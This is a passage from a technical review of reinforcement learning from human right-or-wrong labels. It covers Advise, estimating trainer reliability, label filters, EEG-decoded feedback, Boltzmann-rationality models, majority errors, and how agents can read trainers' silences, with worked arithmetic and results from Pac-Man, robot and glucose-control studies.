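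Yamagata and colleagues reduce this danger by averaging over many states. They give a state more weight in the running estimate of a trainer's C if the trainer has labeled that state often and if the Q-values there are large. Q-values start at zero, so large ones are a rough sign that the agent has learned something about the state. They acknowledge that this only works if the values start near zero. They also let old estimates fade by 2% per update so that the running estimate keeps changing.

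To combine trainers, the agent multiplies their feedback policies, which means adding up their labels using each trainer's own weight. Suppose four trainers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 have each labeled the move up. The first two said "right" and the other two said "wrong", so a vote would be tied. The first two labels multiply the odds for up by 9 and by 4. The third trainer's "wrong" divides the odds by 1.5, and the fourth's multiplies them by 2.33, because that trainer is usually mistaken. The resulting odds are 56 to 1 in favour of up.

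In the small Pac-Man game, eight simulated trainers with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9 each labeled about a fifth of the moves. Averaged across 200 runs, the consistency estimates for all eight converged to the true values over 2,000 games. The agent learned faster than both plain Q-learning and an agent that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer, and nearly as fast as one that knew the true values.

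Yamagata and colleagues call trainers with C below 0.5 adversarial, but an agent that knows C benefits from them if they lie at a constant rate. A saboteur would do better to answer at random, or to label honestly until the agent trusts him and then lie about the moves that matter. A single value of C for each trainer can't capture the second strategy.

A low reliability estimate can also mean that the game's reward function is wrong. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the system should then check both the trainer and the reward function. This seems like good advice, because the agent judges trainers partly by its own reward, so a trainer who sees a danger that the reward function leaves out will look unreliable.

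### Uncertainty about the trainer

Erskine and colleagues replaced the single estimate of C with a probability distribution. Their method, variational inference, also alternates between estimating the best actions and the trainers' reliability, but it tracks the uncertainty in both estimates at each step, so the agent doesn't treat a trainer's C as settled after only a few labels.

The learned policy serves as the prior for which action is best. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the score

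ln π_R(a) + the sum over trainers of κ̄ × Δ(a),

where Δ counts that trainer's labels and κ̄ is the label weight ln(C/(1−C)), averaged over the values of C that the agent still considers possible. This is the Advise product again, with one averaged weight for each trainer.

The distribution for each trainer starts as a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, as if the agent had already seen 100 labels from the trainer, 90 of them correct. This breaks the tie between reliable and reversed trainers, but it is a generous assumption. For a trainer whose true C is 0.3, it takes about 200 labels for the estimate to drop below 0.5, even if the agent knows which of them were wrong. Until then, the agent treats the trainer's wrong labels as probably correct.

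Erskine and colleagues tested the estimation in Pac-Man with true consistencies (C) of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An agent that estimated C did well at all four values, while an agent that always assumed 0.8 did poorly at the three lower ones. The best result came from the agent that assumed 0.8 when that was the true value. The researchers conclude that developers should use a trainer's consistency if they know it and estimate it otherwise.

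### Which moves to ask about

Labeling takes time, so Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose which of its moves to ask about. After a game, it computes the probability that each move it made was the best one available, given the labels and rewards so far. It then asks the trainers to label the moves it is most uncertain about.

The usual measure of uncertainty, Shannon entropy, is highest for a yes-or-no question when the probability is one half. With four moves, however, an agent that knows nothing gives each a probability of 0.25, and that is where the measure ought to peak. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale the probability p first, with N the number of actions:

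p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)).

The agent computes the entropy of p′ instead of p. With four moves, a move with p = 0.25 gets p′ = 0.5 and the maximum score of 1.

The rescaling changes which questions the agent asks. In the earlier worked example, the combined policy assigned probabilities of 0.780 to up, 0.098 to left, 0.073 to down and 0.049 to right. Ordinary entropy is highest for up, at 0.76, and only 0.46 for left. After rescaling, left scores 0.80 and up scores 0.42, so an agent that had made both moves would ask about left, which has no labels, rather than up, which is already well ahead of the other moves.

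Four simulated trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, answered the questions in the grid games. In Pac-Man, an agent scored 547 without labels, 632 with labels on random moves, and 661 with labels on the most uncertain moves. So 85 of the 114 points gained came from having labels, and 29 from choosing them well. The questions clustered around the second pellet, which is hard to reach without passing the ghost.

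Erskine and colleagues then tested a medical task, controlling the blood glucose of patients with type 1 diabetes in the UVA/Padova simulator. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of some insulin treatments. At each step the agent saw the glucose reading, recent carbohydrates, the insulin still active in the body and the time of day, sorted into coarse ranges, and picked one of six insulin doses. A rule-based insulin controller supplied the correct answers, and five simulated trainers (the four above and one with C = 0.7) passed them on with errors. The table gives the percentage of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, averaged over 2,000 training episodes and five runs.

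| Simulated patient | No labels | Labels on random moves | Labels on the most uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

The split is much the same as in Pac-Man. In each patient, labels on random moves account for 70% to 80% of the gain, and choosing which moves to label adds the rest. These figures include the early episodes, so they mostly measure how fast the agent learned. Erskine and colleagues compared only the three learning agents, so the figures don't show whether the agent ended up better than the controller that provided the answers.

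Choosing questions this way may also make C harder to estimate, because the agent's own experience can't show whether a trainer answered correctly about the moves it is most uncertain about. With several trainers it can still compare their answers, but with a single trainer it would learn more about C by occasionally asking about a move it already understands. Erskine and colleagues don't test this. They say that any real application would need testing against adversarial teachers, and they plan to collect labels from people, since every trainer so far has been a program.

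### Correcting individual labels

Another approach leaves the trainer's C alone and judges each label separately. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz do this with a filter called REPaIR, which sits between the trainer and the learning algorithm. For each pairing of a move and a label, the filter records the highest total reward the agent has earned in any episode that included the pairing. It then rescales that total so that the worst result on record is 0 and the best is 1. The agent's trust in a "right" label is this number, and its trust in a "wrong" label is one minus the number. The filter keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

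If the trainer calls a step into the ghost "right", every game with that step ends at about −500, so the trust is close to 0 and the label becomes a "wrong". The filter misses smaller errors. A harmless detour loses 2 points in a game worth about 510, so a "right" for the detour has a trust of 0.998 and is kept, even though the detour was not the best move. The filter also needs a correct reward function, for the same reason that Yamagata and colleagues needed the agent's reward.

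Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated task of putting four objects in one bin and two in another. They made the labels correct in a chosen percentage of the states and wrong in the rest. They compared filtered policy shaping, with C fixed at 0.8, to unfiltered policy shaping at ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.99. When 40% of the states had correct labels, the filtered agent did significantly better than all ten unfiltered agents. When every label was correct, it did better than six and worse than three.

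Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that the filter matched or improved on policy shaping at every level of label quality, meaning that it did at least as well as most of the ten settings of C. Five of those settings were below 0.5 and so assumed a reversed trainer, which makes them easy to outperform when the labels are good. The filter is useful to someone who has no idea how good the trainer is, but their results show that matching C to the real quality of the labels works best. Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz's *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* considers inattentive trainers as well as inaccurate ones.

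When the agent has no reward function, it needs another way to tell correct labels from wrong ones. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) uses a small set of labels known to be correct to train a classifier that predicts whether a move would get a positive or negative label. It then compares the classifier's predictions with the incoming labels. If the trainer is wrong 30% of the time, the agent keeps the 70% of labels that agree best with the classifier, reverses some of those that disagree most and drops the rest. The classifier continues to learn from the filtered labels.

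Li and colleagues report that an agent could learn three standard control tasks with up to 40% of the labels wrong. But their method assumes the error rate is already known, whereas Yamagata and colleagues set out to estimate it, and all the labels came from a program. A large supply of labels can also compensate for errors. In a pole-balancing task, an agent that didn't filter its labels still learned with 40% of them wrong when the supply was unlimited.

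### Labels from machines

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also used a camera system to train a robot arm to grasp a cup. The system gave a positive label when the gripper moved closer to the cup and a negative one otherwise. The arm completely blocked the camera's view in a quarter of the positions, and the system then labeled good moves as bad. Policy shaping scored 1,788 with the filter. Without it, the score was 1,680 at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not statistically significant.

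One advantage of a machine source is that developers can measure its C directly by testing it on cases where they know the right answer. This check also keeps them from confusing a reliable source with one whose labels are reversed. The same check would work for a language model that labels an agent's actions.

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, did this for labels decoded from brain activity. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response, the error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect. A person watched a simulated robot drive around obstacles, one move every 1.5 seconds, while a classifier predicted from the electrical signal whether the person had noticed an error. To train the classifier, Akinola and colleagues computed the optimal move at each step with a path-finding algorithm, so they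 knew which moves were wrong.

The classifier was right 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the person. Under Advise, an agent choosing among four moves would need about 8 labels on the best move to be 95% sure of it at C = 0.75, and about 210 at C = 0.55. These accuracy figures are also rough, because the test set was only about 48 moves (8% of about 600). The margin of error is around 14 percentage points either way, so a classifier that scored 65% could be barely better than chance.

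Akinola and colleagues trained a very small neural network on about 1,000 labels to predict which move the person would approve of, without weighting the labels by their measured accuracy. The robot followed the network's choices in some of its early episodes, and did so less often as training went on. This resembles Control Sharing, except that the robot switches between episodes rather than between moves. The robot learned to reach the goal and avoid obstacles better than one that had only the reward for reaching the goal. Even poor labels were useful here, because a robot that explores at random almost never reaches the goal and so has nothing to learn from.

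*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) reports that decoded brain signals beat manual feedback on accuracy, delay and comfort in tests with people. The shorter delay matters for Advise because it assumes that each label refers to the move just made.

Most of this research nevertheless turns the signal into reward. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and move it past obstacles. At each step, the arm received extra reward equal to one minus the decoded probability of an error. By the last third of training, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% for an arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, and 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-designed reward. The signals came from a public recording of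 12 people watching a robot make errors, not from people watching this arm learn.

Kim and colleagues had to choose how much weight to give the signal. They tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the largest worked best. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also found that the results for an arm with seven joints depended on this weight. An agent that read the same signals as labels could instead get its weights from the decoder's accuracy, without trying out values on the task. That accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most of the 12 people, which corresponds to a κ between 0.85 and 2.20.

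## Is a fixed error rate the right model of a trainer?

An agent that estimates C for each trainer still uses one number for all of that trainer's judgments. Setting C = 0.8 assumes the trainer is as likely to misjudge a step into the ghost as a choice between two routes that differ by a couple of points. Most people would surely judge the ghost step correctly more often. Machine learning researchers usually describe this with Boltzmann rationality, a model in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

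### A constant rate and a rate that follows the value gap

Suppose a trainer compares two moves, and call the difference between their Q-values the value gap. Under Boltzmann rationality, the trainer judges correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)).

The rationality parameter β sets how sensitive the trainer is to differences in value. A trainer with β = 0 guesses at random, and one with a very large β almost never makes a mistake.

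Advise uses the constant C in place of this expression. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

β × gap = ln(C/(1−C)),

and the right-hand side is the label weight κ. So under the Boltzmann model a label's weight is β times the gap, and an agent that uses the same C everywhere in effect assumes the same gap in every state. With β = 1 and C = 0.8, that gap is 1.39 points.

| Value gap | Chance of a correct judgment at β = 1 | Factor by which one label should change the odds | Factor Advise uses at C = 0.8 |
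|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 | 4 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 | 4 |

At a gap of 0.1, the trainer is nearly guessing, and Advise gives the labels far too much weight. This does little harm, because the wrong move is only a tenth of a point worse. At a gap of 5, Advise gives the labels too little weight. The agent needs about four labels that agree to reach the confidence that one should have given it, and it may lose games in the meantime.

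The constant rate is safer in one respect, because it allows for slips even when the best action is obvious. At a gap of 5, a Boltzmann trainer with β = 1 errs about once in 150 judgments, however tired or distracted. A person who presses the wrong button one time in twenty errs more often than that, even when the ghost is one square away. An agent that assumed the Boltzmann rate would treat such a slip as near-proof that the fatal move was good.

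The Boltzmann model also needs the values of the moves, which the agent is still trying to learn. The agent could use its own estimates, but if it starts with equal Q-values, every gap is zero and the labels have no weight. It would then ignore the trainer when the trainer is most useful. Advise doesn't need the values because the probability it assigns to a label depends only on which move is best. Unlike C, β also depends on the game's scoring, so if every score were multiplied by ten, β would have to be divided by ten to describe the same person.

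Researchers who use the Boltzmann model therefore usually treat the reward as unknown and infer it from people's choices. The gap in reward between two moves is probably large if a person prefers one of them 99 times out of 100, and probably small if they prefer it 52 times. But researchers can infer only β × gap from the choices, so they can't tell a careless person facing a large gap from a careful person facing a small one.

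### The case for the Boltzmann model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many kinds of human feedback are choices from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. Someone who compares two routes chooses between them, someone who demonstrates a route chooses it from all possible routes, and someone who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue. In each case, the probability that the person chooses an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where the reward is that of the behaviour the option stands for. A robot can multiply the likelihoods of a demonstration, a comparison and a press of the off switch, with a separate β for each, to get one estimate of what the person wants. A constant C can't combine feedback this way, because it covers only judgments of right and wrong.

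Jeon and colleagues also fit praise and punishment into this scheme, citing the 2013 work on Advise as an example of that kind of feedback. They interpret "good" as a preference for the route the robot took over the route the person expected. If the person expected the best route and the robot took it, the two routes have equal reward, so the probability of "good" is one half, whereas under Advise it is C.

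Jeon and colleagues base their justification for the formula on Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices are worth, on average, ε less than the best option. Many probability distributions fit that description. Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no further assumptions. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger ε gives a smaller β.

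The entropy argument covers one set of options at a time. A trainer who errs 20% of the time loses an average of 1 point when the gap is 5, which corresponds to a β of 0.28, and 0.02 points when the gap is 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 13.9. With two moves, any error rate fits the formula for some β, so a trainer with a constant C is also Boltzmann-rational in each state, with a β that changes from state to state. The prediction that people make fewer mistakes when the gap is large comes from assuming that β is the same across states, which the entropy argument doesn't justify. That assumption is a plausible guess about people, but it needs its own evidence.

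### Objections that apply to both models

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice and an expert can be reliable judges of different things. A doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, tire and lose interest during training. Lindner and El-Assady report no experiments, and concede that simple models make learning tractable and realistic ones will probably make it harder.

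All three complaints also apply to a constant C. Estimating C for each trainer makes the model personal, and letting old estimates fade, as Yamagata and colleagues do, makes it somewhat dynamic, but neither step makes it contextual. The Boltzmann model captures one part of the context, which is how much is at stake in the choice. Griffith and colleagues suspected that a static C would be insufficient for real people.

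Another objection is that people may not have consistent values. The Boltzmann model gives every option a single value. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the gap in value is 1 for each pair at β = 1, so they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that human preferences can form cycles, with A over B, B over C, and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. A cycle has no best action for a label to identify, so Advise fails here too.

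Cycles also matter when the trainer is a language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether random noise around a single ranking could explain language models' inconsistent choices, such as those of GPT-OSS 20B on moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine. It rejects that explanation for nearly all combinations of model and dataset.

### What happens when the assumed β is wrong

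Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who gave a robot demonstrations, comparisons or stop signals in small grid worlds. The robot had to infer the reward from this feedback. One version assumed β = 1, another knew the true β, and a third fitted β to 20 earlier pieces of feedback about rewards it already knew. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the robot that assumed β = 1 did significantly worse than the one that fitted β, which did about as well as the one that knew the true β. Assuming too low a β did much less harm.

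A small example illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose a person compares two routes five times and picks the same one four times. That route may be better by 3 points and the person made one mistake, or the routes may be equally good and the person was choosing at random. Random choice gives this sequence a probability of 0.031, whatever the value of β, the person's sensitivity to differences in value. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, the sequence has a probability of 0.082 under the first explanation, so the robot favours the route chosen four times. If it assumes β = 2, that probability falls to 0.0025, because a person that sensitive would almost never make a 3-point mistake, and the robot concludes that the routes are probably equal. If the route really is better by 3 points, one mistake in five corresponds to a β of about 0.46, which is close to the lower assumption.

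Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward fits the choices as well as any other reward does, whatever β is assumed. They advise underestimating β when no accurate estimate is available.

That is the opposite of the 2013 advice to choose a slight overestimate of C, mostly because the set-ups differ. In Advise, four "right" labels and one "wrong" give Δ = 3, which favours the move at any Ĉ above 0.5, so raising Ĉ further only makes the agent follow the labels more firmly. The 2013 trainer also commented often enough for later labels to cancel a mistake, whereas the robot of Ghosal and colleagues had five pieces of feedback and no reward of its own to check them against. For an untested trainer, underestimating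 C is the better default.

Fitting β has limits. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, and found that a fitted β improved learning from people who were short-sighted or who responded mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, but not from people who misjudged how likely good outcomes were. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. In a test with seven real people, too few to settle much, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult, and made little difference to comparisons, which were easy.

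*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward because a larger one is out of view. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. A Pac-Man trainer who doesn't notice where the ghost is heading makes the same kind of mistake, and will make it again in the same position.

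How wrong can a model of people be before the results become useless? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers for robots that learn from demonstrations:

- The bad news concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. A person's behaviour can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the robot to a badly wrong reward. The proof places the small differences exactly on the actions the robot happened to observe.
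- The good news depends on a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some part of the reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the model's average error over the states the person visits.

Their experiments in grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, including some with data from real people, supported the optimistic answer. Demonstrations differ from labels, but the contrast probably applies to both. An estimate of C that is slightly wrong everywhere should do little damage, while errors concentrated on particular moves can do a lot.

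### What studies of real annotators add

Recent studies of human error mostly concern people who compare or annotate material, so they bear only indirectly on labels for single moves. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people learned the true reward and then compared pairs of short behaviour segments, so the researchers could fit a Boltzmann scale to choices whose correct values they knew. The value could be either the reward collected during a segment or regret, the amount by which the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Showing people one of these numbers moved their choices towards the matching model, so the value gap in the formula depends partly on what the screen shows. Regret is the closer match to Advise, in which "right" means that no better move was available.

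People also differ in ways that aren't errors. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a model of this family to clinicians' ratings of possible answers to mental health care questions, with separate parameters for each clinician. The researchers assume that most differences between clinicians are legitimate, because some experts accept more answers than others. Advise has no parameter for strictness, so it treats a lenient trainer as an unreliable one.

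Attention is another source of variation. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes giving each annotator a commitment level, where 1 is the ideal Boltzmann-type annotator and 0 is random labeling. In an alternative version, the annotator has two hidden modes. Suppose one mode is careful, the other is a coin flip, and the annotator is careful 60% of the time. With β = 1, this annotator is right 79.6% of the time at a gap of 5 and 51.5% at a gap of 0.1. They resemble a trainer with C = 0.8 when the choice is easy and a guesser when it is hard. This seems more realistic than a fixed error rate or a Boltzmann model alone, since people slip on obvious cases and struggle with close ones.

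*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express no underlying preference, because people will answer a question they have no view on. An agent can give these answers no weight, but it first has to recognize them, and researchers don't yet have good tools for that.

### When most trainers make the same mistake

Both models treat mistakes as independent from one label to the next. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) instead splits a labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable habits of the annotator and the noise of the occasion. Asking the same person again averages out only the noise of the occasion, while asking many people also averages out their individual habits. Neither removes an error that most people make because of the item itself.

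Suppose a move in Pac-Man looks good but is wrong, and 60% of trainers approve of it. A hundred labels then contain about 60 "right" and 40 "wrong", so Δ is 20. With Ĉ = 0.8, each net "right" label multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds favouring the wrong move over an unlabeled one are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one.

If Advise's assumptions were true, 60 approvals out of 100 would almost never occur. With C = 0.8, a best move should get about 80 approvals out of 100 and a wrong move about 20. The probability of exactly 60 is about two in a million for a best move and two in a billion billion for a wrong one. Both explanations fit the data very poorly, but the agent still becomes practically certain that the move is best, because that explanation fits less poorly.

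More labels make this worse. A thousand labels with the same split give Δ = 200, and the odds become a number with 121 digits. Estimating C from the labels lowers the odds but doesn't stop them from growing. If the agent learns that C is 0.6, the odds after a hundred labels are still 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one. The Boltzmann model also can't describe a steady 60% majority for a move that isn't better, because at any positive β the better move wins more than half of the judgments.

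Psychologists have known for decades that a majority of people can make the same mistake. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright woman who cared about social justice as a student, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Asking ten thousand people instead of a hundred would still produce a wrong majority.

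Milder cases arise in ordinary labeling work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people checking machine-made annotations had a weak tendency to report too few errors, apparently to save effort. Chatbot users who approve of flattering replies may also be making a shared mistake.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) tries to model errors that one person repeats. It assigns probabilities to whole ways of behaving instead of to separate choices, so under this model someone who has made a particular mistake is likely to make it again. It predicted human behaviour better than ordinary Boltzmann rationality, but the paper left its use for learning rewards to future research.

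### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to cap Δ. If the agent never counts beyond 5 in either direction, labels at Ĉ = 0.8 can give a move odds of at most 1,024 to one over an unlabeled move, which the agent's own losses can realistically outweigh. If the best move has also reached the cap, the labels favor neither move, and the agent chooses between them based on the game's reward. The drawback is that a thousand honest labels then count no more than five.

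The per-action formula already limits the effect of praise in this way, but not the effect of criticism. If 60% of trainers disapprove of the best move, an agent using that formula will almost never choose it.

Another remedy is to discount repeated labels. Survey statisticians do this when answers are correlated, by replacing the number of answers n with an effective number

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred labels count as about 9, so the Δ of 20 shrinks to 1.8 and the odds fall from a trillion to about 13 to one. However many labels arrive at the same 60–40 split, the odds never exceed 16 to one. Somebody has to estimate ρ, and correct labels lose weight as well. A cruder version counts each trainer once per move, which stops one stubborn person from dominating but doesn't help when a majority is wrong.

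Giving each state its own error rate lets the agent trust labels less on difficult choices than on easy ones. But because the rate applies equally to every label in a state, it can only make the agent follow the majority less firmly, not overturn it.

Griffith and colleagues tested none of these remedies. Their simulated trainer made each mistake independently, so their experiments couldn't have revealed the problem. The figures for the cap and the discount are only arithmetic and don't show how well an agent would learn with either remedy. Weighting labels differently does have some experimental support.

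Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained language models on comparisons between a correct answer and one that showed a known cognitive bias. The biased answer won three comparisons out of four. A separate language model, the judge, estimated the probability D that the chosen answer was biased, and the comparison then received its own rationality parameter,

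β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply β falls. Horter and colleagues chose both by trying values on a validation set.

On 2,900 test questions, the model trained with these weights gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Models trained with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, or set at random, were correct less than 2% of the time. No fixed β could help, because β changes how strongly the model follows the majority but not which answer the majority favors. Similarly, Δ keeps its sign at any Ĉ above 0.5. When the biased answer won five comparisons out of six, the model trained with the adjusted weights was still correct 53.5% of the time.

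Horter and colleagues judge the chosen answer rather than the question, so a person who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight, while those who fall into it lose theirs. The method depends on how well the judge can tell these answers apart. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which it performed close to chance. The judge also needed 20 examples with known answers for each kind of bias, to find the kinds on which it tended to give the opposite of the right verdict. Because the researchers generated the biased preferences themselves, we can conclude from the result that such weights can overturn a shared mistake, but not how often a judge would recognize the mistakes real annotators make.

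An agent with a reliable reward can use it, instead of a judge, to correct a trainer's labels, as the REPaIR filter of Kessler Faulkner and colleagues does. The filter succeeded with poor labels from simulated trainers that were always wrong in the same states. This is evidence that a reward can correct errors that more labels would only reinforce.

When there is no such reward, as with most questions people ask a chatbot, a judge has only its own opinion to go on when it overrules people. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, because a language model decides that people didn't mean what they chose. They defend overruling people only for biases that psychologists have documented in long-running experiments.

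## What do real people's labels and silences mean?

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a program that labeled moves exactly as the algorithm assumes a trainer will. Two years later, Cederborg and colleagues tested it with labels from 26 volunteers.

Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised on one video, and then judged recorded games on two new boards, numbered 2 and 3. Pac-Man paused after every move, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or no key. The researchers had played the recorded games themselves, winning some and losing others. Every volunteer judged the same moves.

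For each volunteer, the researchers then trained Q-learning agents that combined that person's labels with the game's reward. They used the per-action formula with C set to 0.7 and kept the labels fixed throughout. Because Q-learning always finds the best policy on these boards eventually, they scored each agent by its average performance over 1,000 games, which mostly measures how fast it learned.

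| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers' labels added twice as many points as the oracle's on board 2 (36 versus 18) and more than three times as many on board 3 (59 versus 18). Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to be useful trainers but worse than the oracle.

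The 95% confidence intervals for the volunteers are only about 1 point either way on board 2 and 4 on board 3, because the researchers counted each volunteer's 30 training runs as separate results. If we count only the 26 people, the intervals could be as wide as 6 and 22 points either way. The volunteers still beat the oracle, by 18 points on board 2 and 41 on board 3.

### Why people beat the oracle

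The oracle based its labels on one policy that always won. It labeled a move good if it matched that policy and bad if it didn't, even when the move was part of another way to win. Its labels were sound where only one move would escape the ghost, and it never recommended walking into the ghost. But a volunteer could approve of several good routes. The oracle also gave no labels for moves it had not tried while learning its policy, so it may have given fewer labels as well as worse ones. Cederborg and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

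Mistaken criticism is especially harmful under the per-action formula. At C = 0.7, one "right" multiplies a move's weight by 1.4 relative to an unlabeled move, and one "wrong" multiplies it by 0.6. The oracle's criticism of a winning move therefore does more damage than a lenient volunteer's praise for a decent one.

This result seems to conflict with the simulations of Sahni and colleagues, where agents learned faster from a trainer who approved only one path. The results probably differ because of when the trainers commented. Sahni's simulated trainers judged the agent while it explored, so an agent that left the approved path would soon return to it and be praised. In the Pac-Man study, the labels covered only the moves in the videos. Where the researchers had won by a different route from the oracle's, the oracle criticized their route and had no chance to praise its own.

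### Silence after three moves in ten

On average, the volunteers said nothing after 30% of the moves. Advise ignores these silences, but a person who watches a move and doesn't comment may still have an opinion of it.

To test whether instructions could give silence a meaning, the researchers split the volunteers into two groups of 13. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and asked it to press "bad" whenever he could have done better and "correct" only when sure that the move was the best. They told the other group that silence would mean he could have done better, and asked it to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the earlier games again, flipped left to right so that they looked new.

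Telling people that silence meant "no mistake" lowered performance by 15 points on board 2 and 42 on board 3, which erased the volunteers' advantage over the oracle. Telling another group the opposite lowered it by only 3 points on each board. Everyone had worked without these instructions first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the drop, but not the gap between the two groups. With 13 people in each group, chance could explain some of that gap. The instruction itself may also have contributed, since a trainer who must criticize every move that isn't the best ends up behaving much like the oracle.

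The researchers also kept the labels fixed and changed how the agent read the silences. Counting each silence as a "good" made the agent learn faster, especially on board 3. This was true even with labels from people who had been told that silence would count against Pac-Man.

Another test weakens the evidence that people mean silence as approval. Cederborg and colleagues trained one agent on a "good" for every move in the videos and another on a "bad" for every move, with no human judgment in either. The agent with only "good" labels did significantly better. A player who moves at random almost always dies, whereas the researchers won some of the recorded games, so a move from the videos is likely to be better than one the agent knows nothing about. An agent that reads silence as approval is therefore partly copying the researchers. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this and say that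 answering the question requires tasks where the recorded play is worse. They also suspect that the answer differs from person to person, with silence meaning "fine, but not the best" from one trainer, "poor, but not a disaster" from another, and nothing from a third.

### A trainer who only praises

Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog does the right thing and do nothing when it doesn't. Silence from such a trainer probably means the dog made a mistake. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues present SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), an algorithm that can learn from such silences.

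SABL assumes that the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and that this judgment is correct with probability C. The trainer then decides whether to say so, staying silent with probability μ₊ after judging an action right and μ₋ after judging it wrong. These three numbers determine the likelihood of each response. The examples in brackets are for a trainer who mostly praises, with C = 0.8, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9.

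| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Right" | C(1−μ₊) (0.72) | (1−C)(1−μ₊) (0.18) |
| "Wrong" | (1−C)(1−μ₋) (0.02) | C(1−μ₋) (0.08) |
| Silence | Cμ₊ + (1−C)μ₋ (0.26) | (1−C)μ₊ + Cμ₋ (0.74) |

The two kinds of label carry the same weight as in Advise, since each changes the odds by a factor of 4. But silence is now evidence too, because it is 2.85 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Suppose Pac-Man moves up, the trainer says nothing, and the agent has no other labels. The probability that up is the best of the four moves falls from 0.25 to 0.105, and the probability for each of the other three rises to 0.298. An Advise agent would leave all four at 0.25.

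If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it tells the agent nothing. The trainer then comments with the same probability after every action, which is what Advise assumes, with L = 1−μ. For labels alone, the one-best version of Advise is thus a special case of SABL. In general, an action's score is

κΔ(a) + ω n₀(a),

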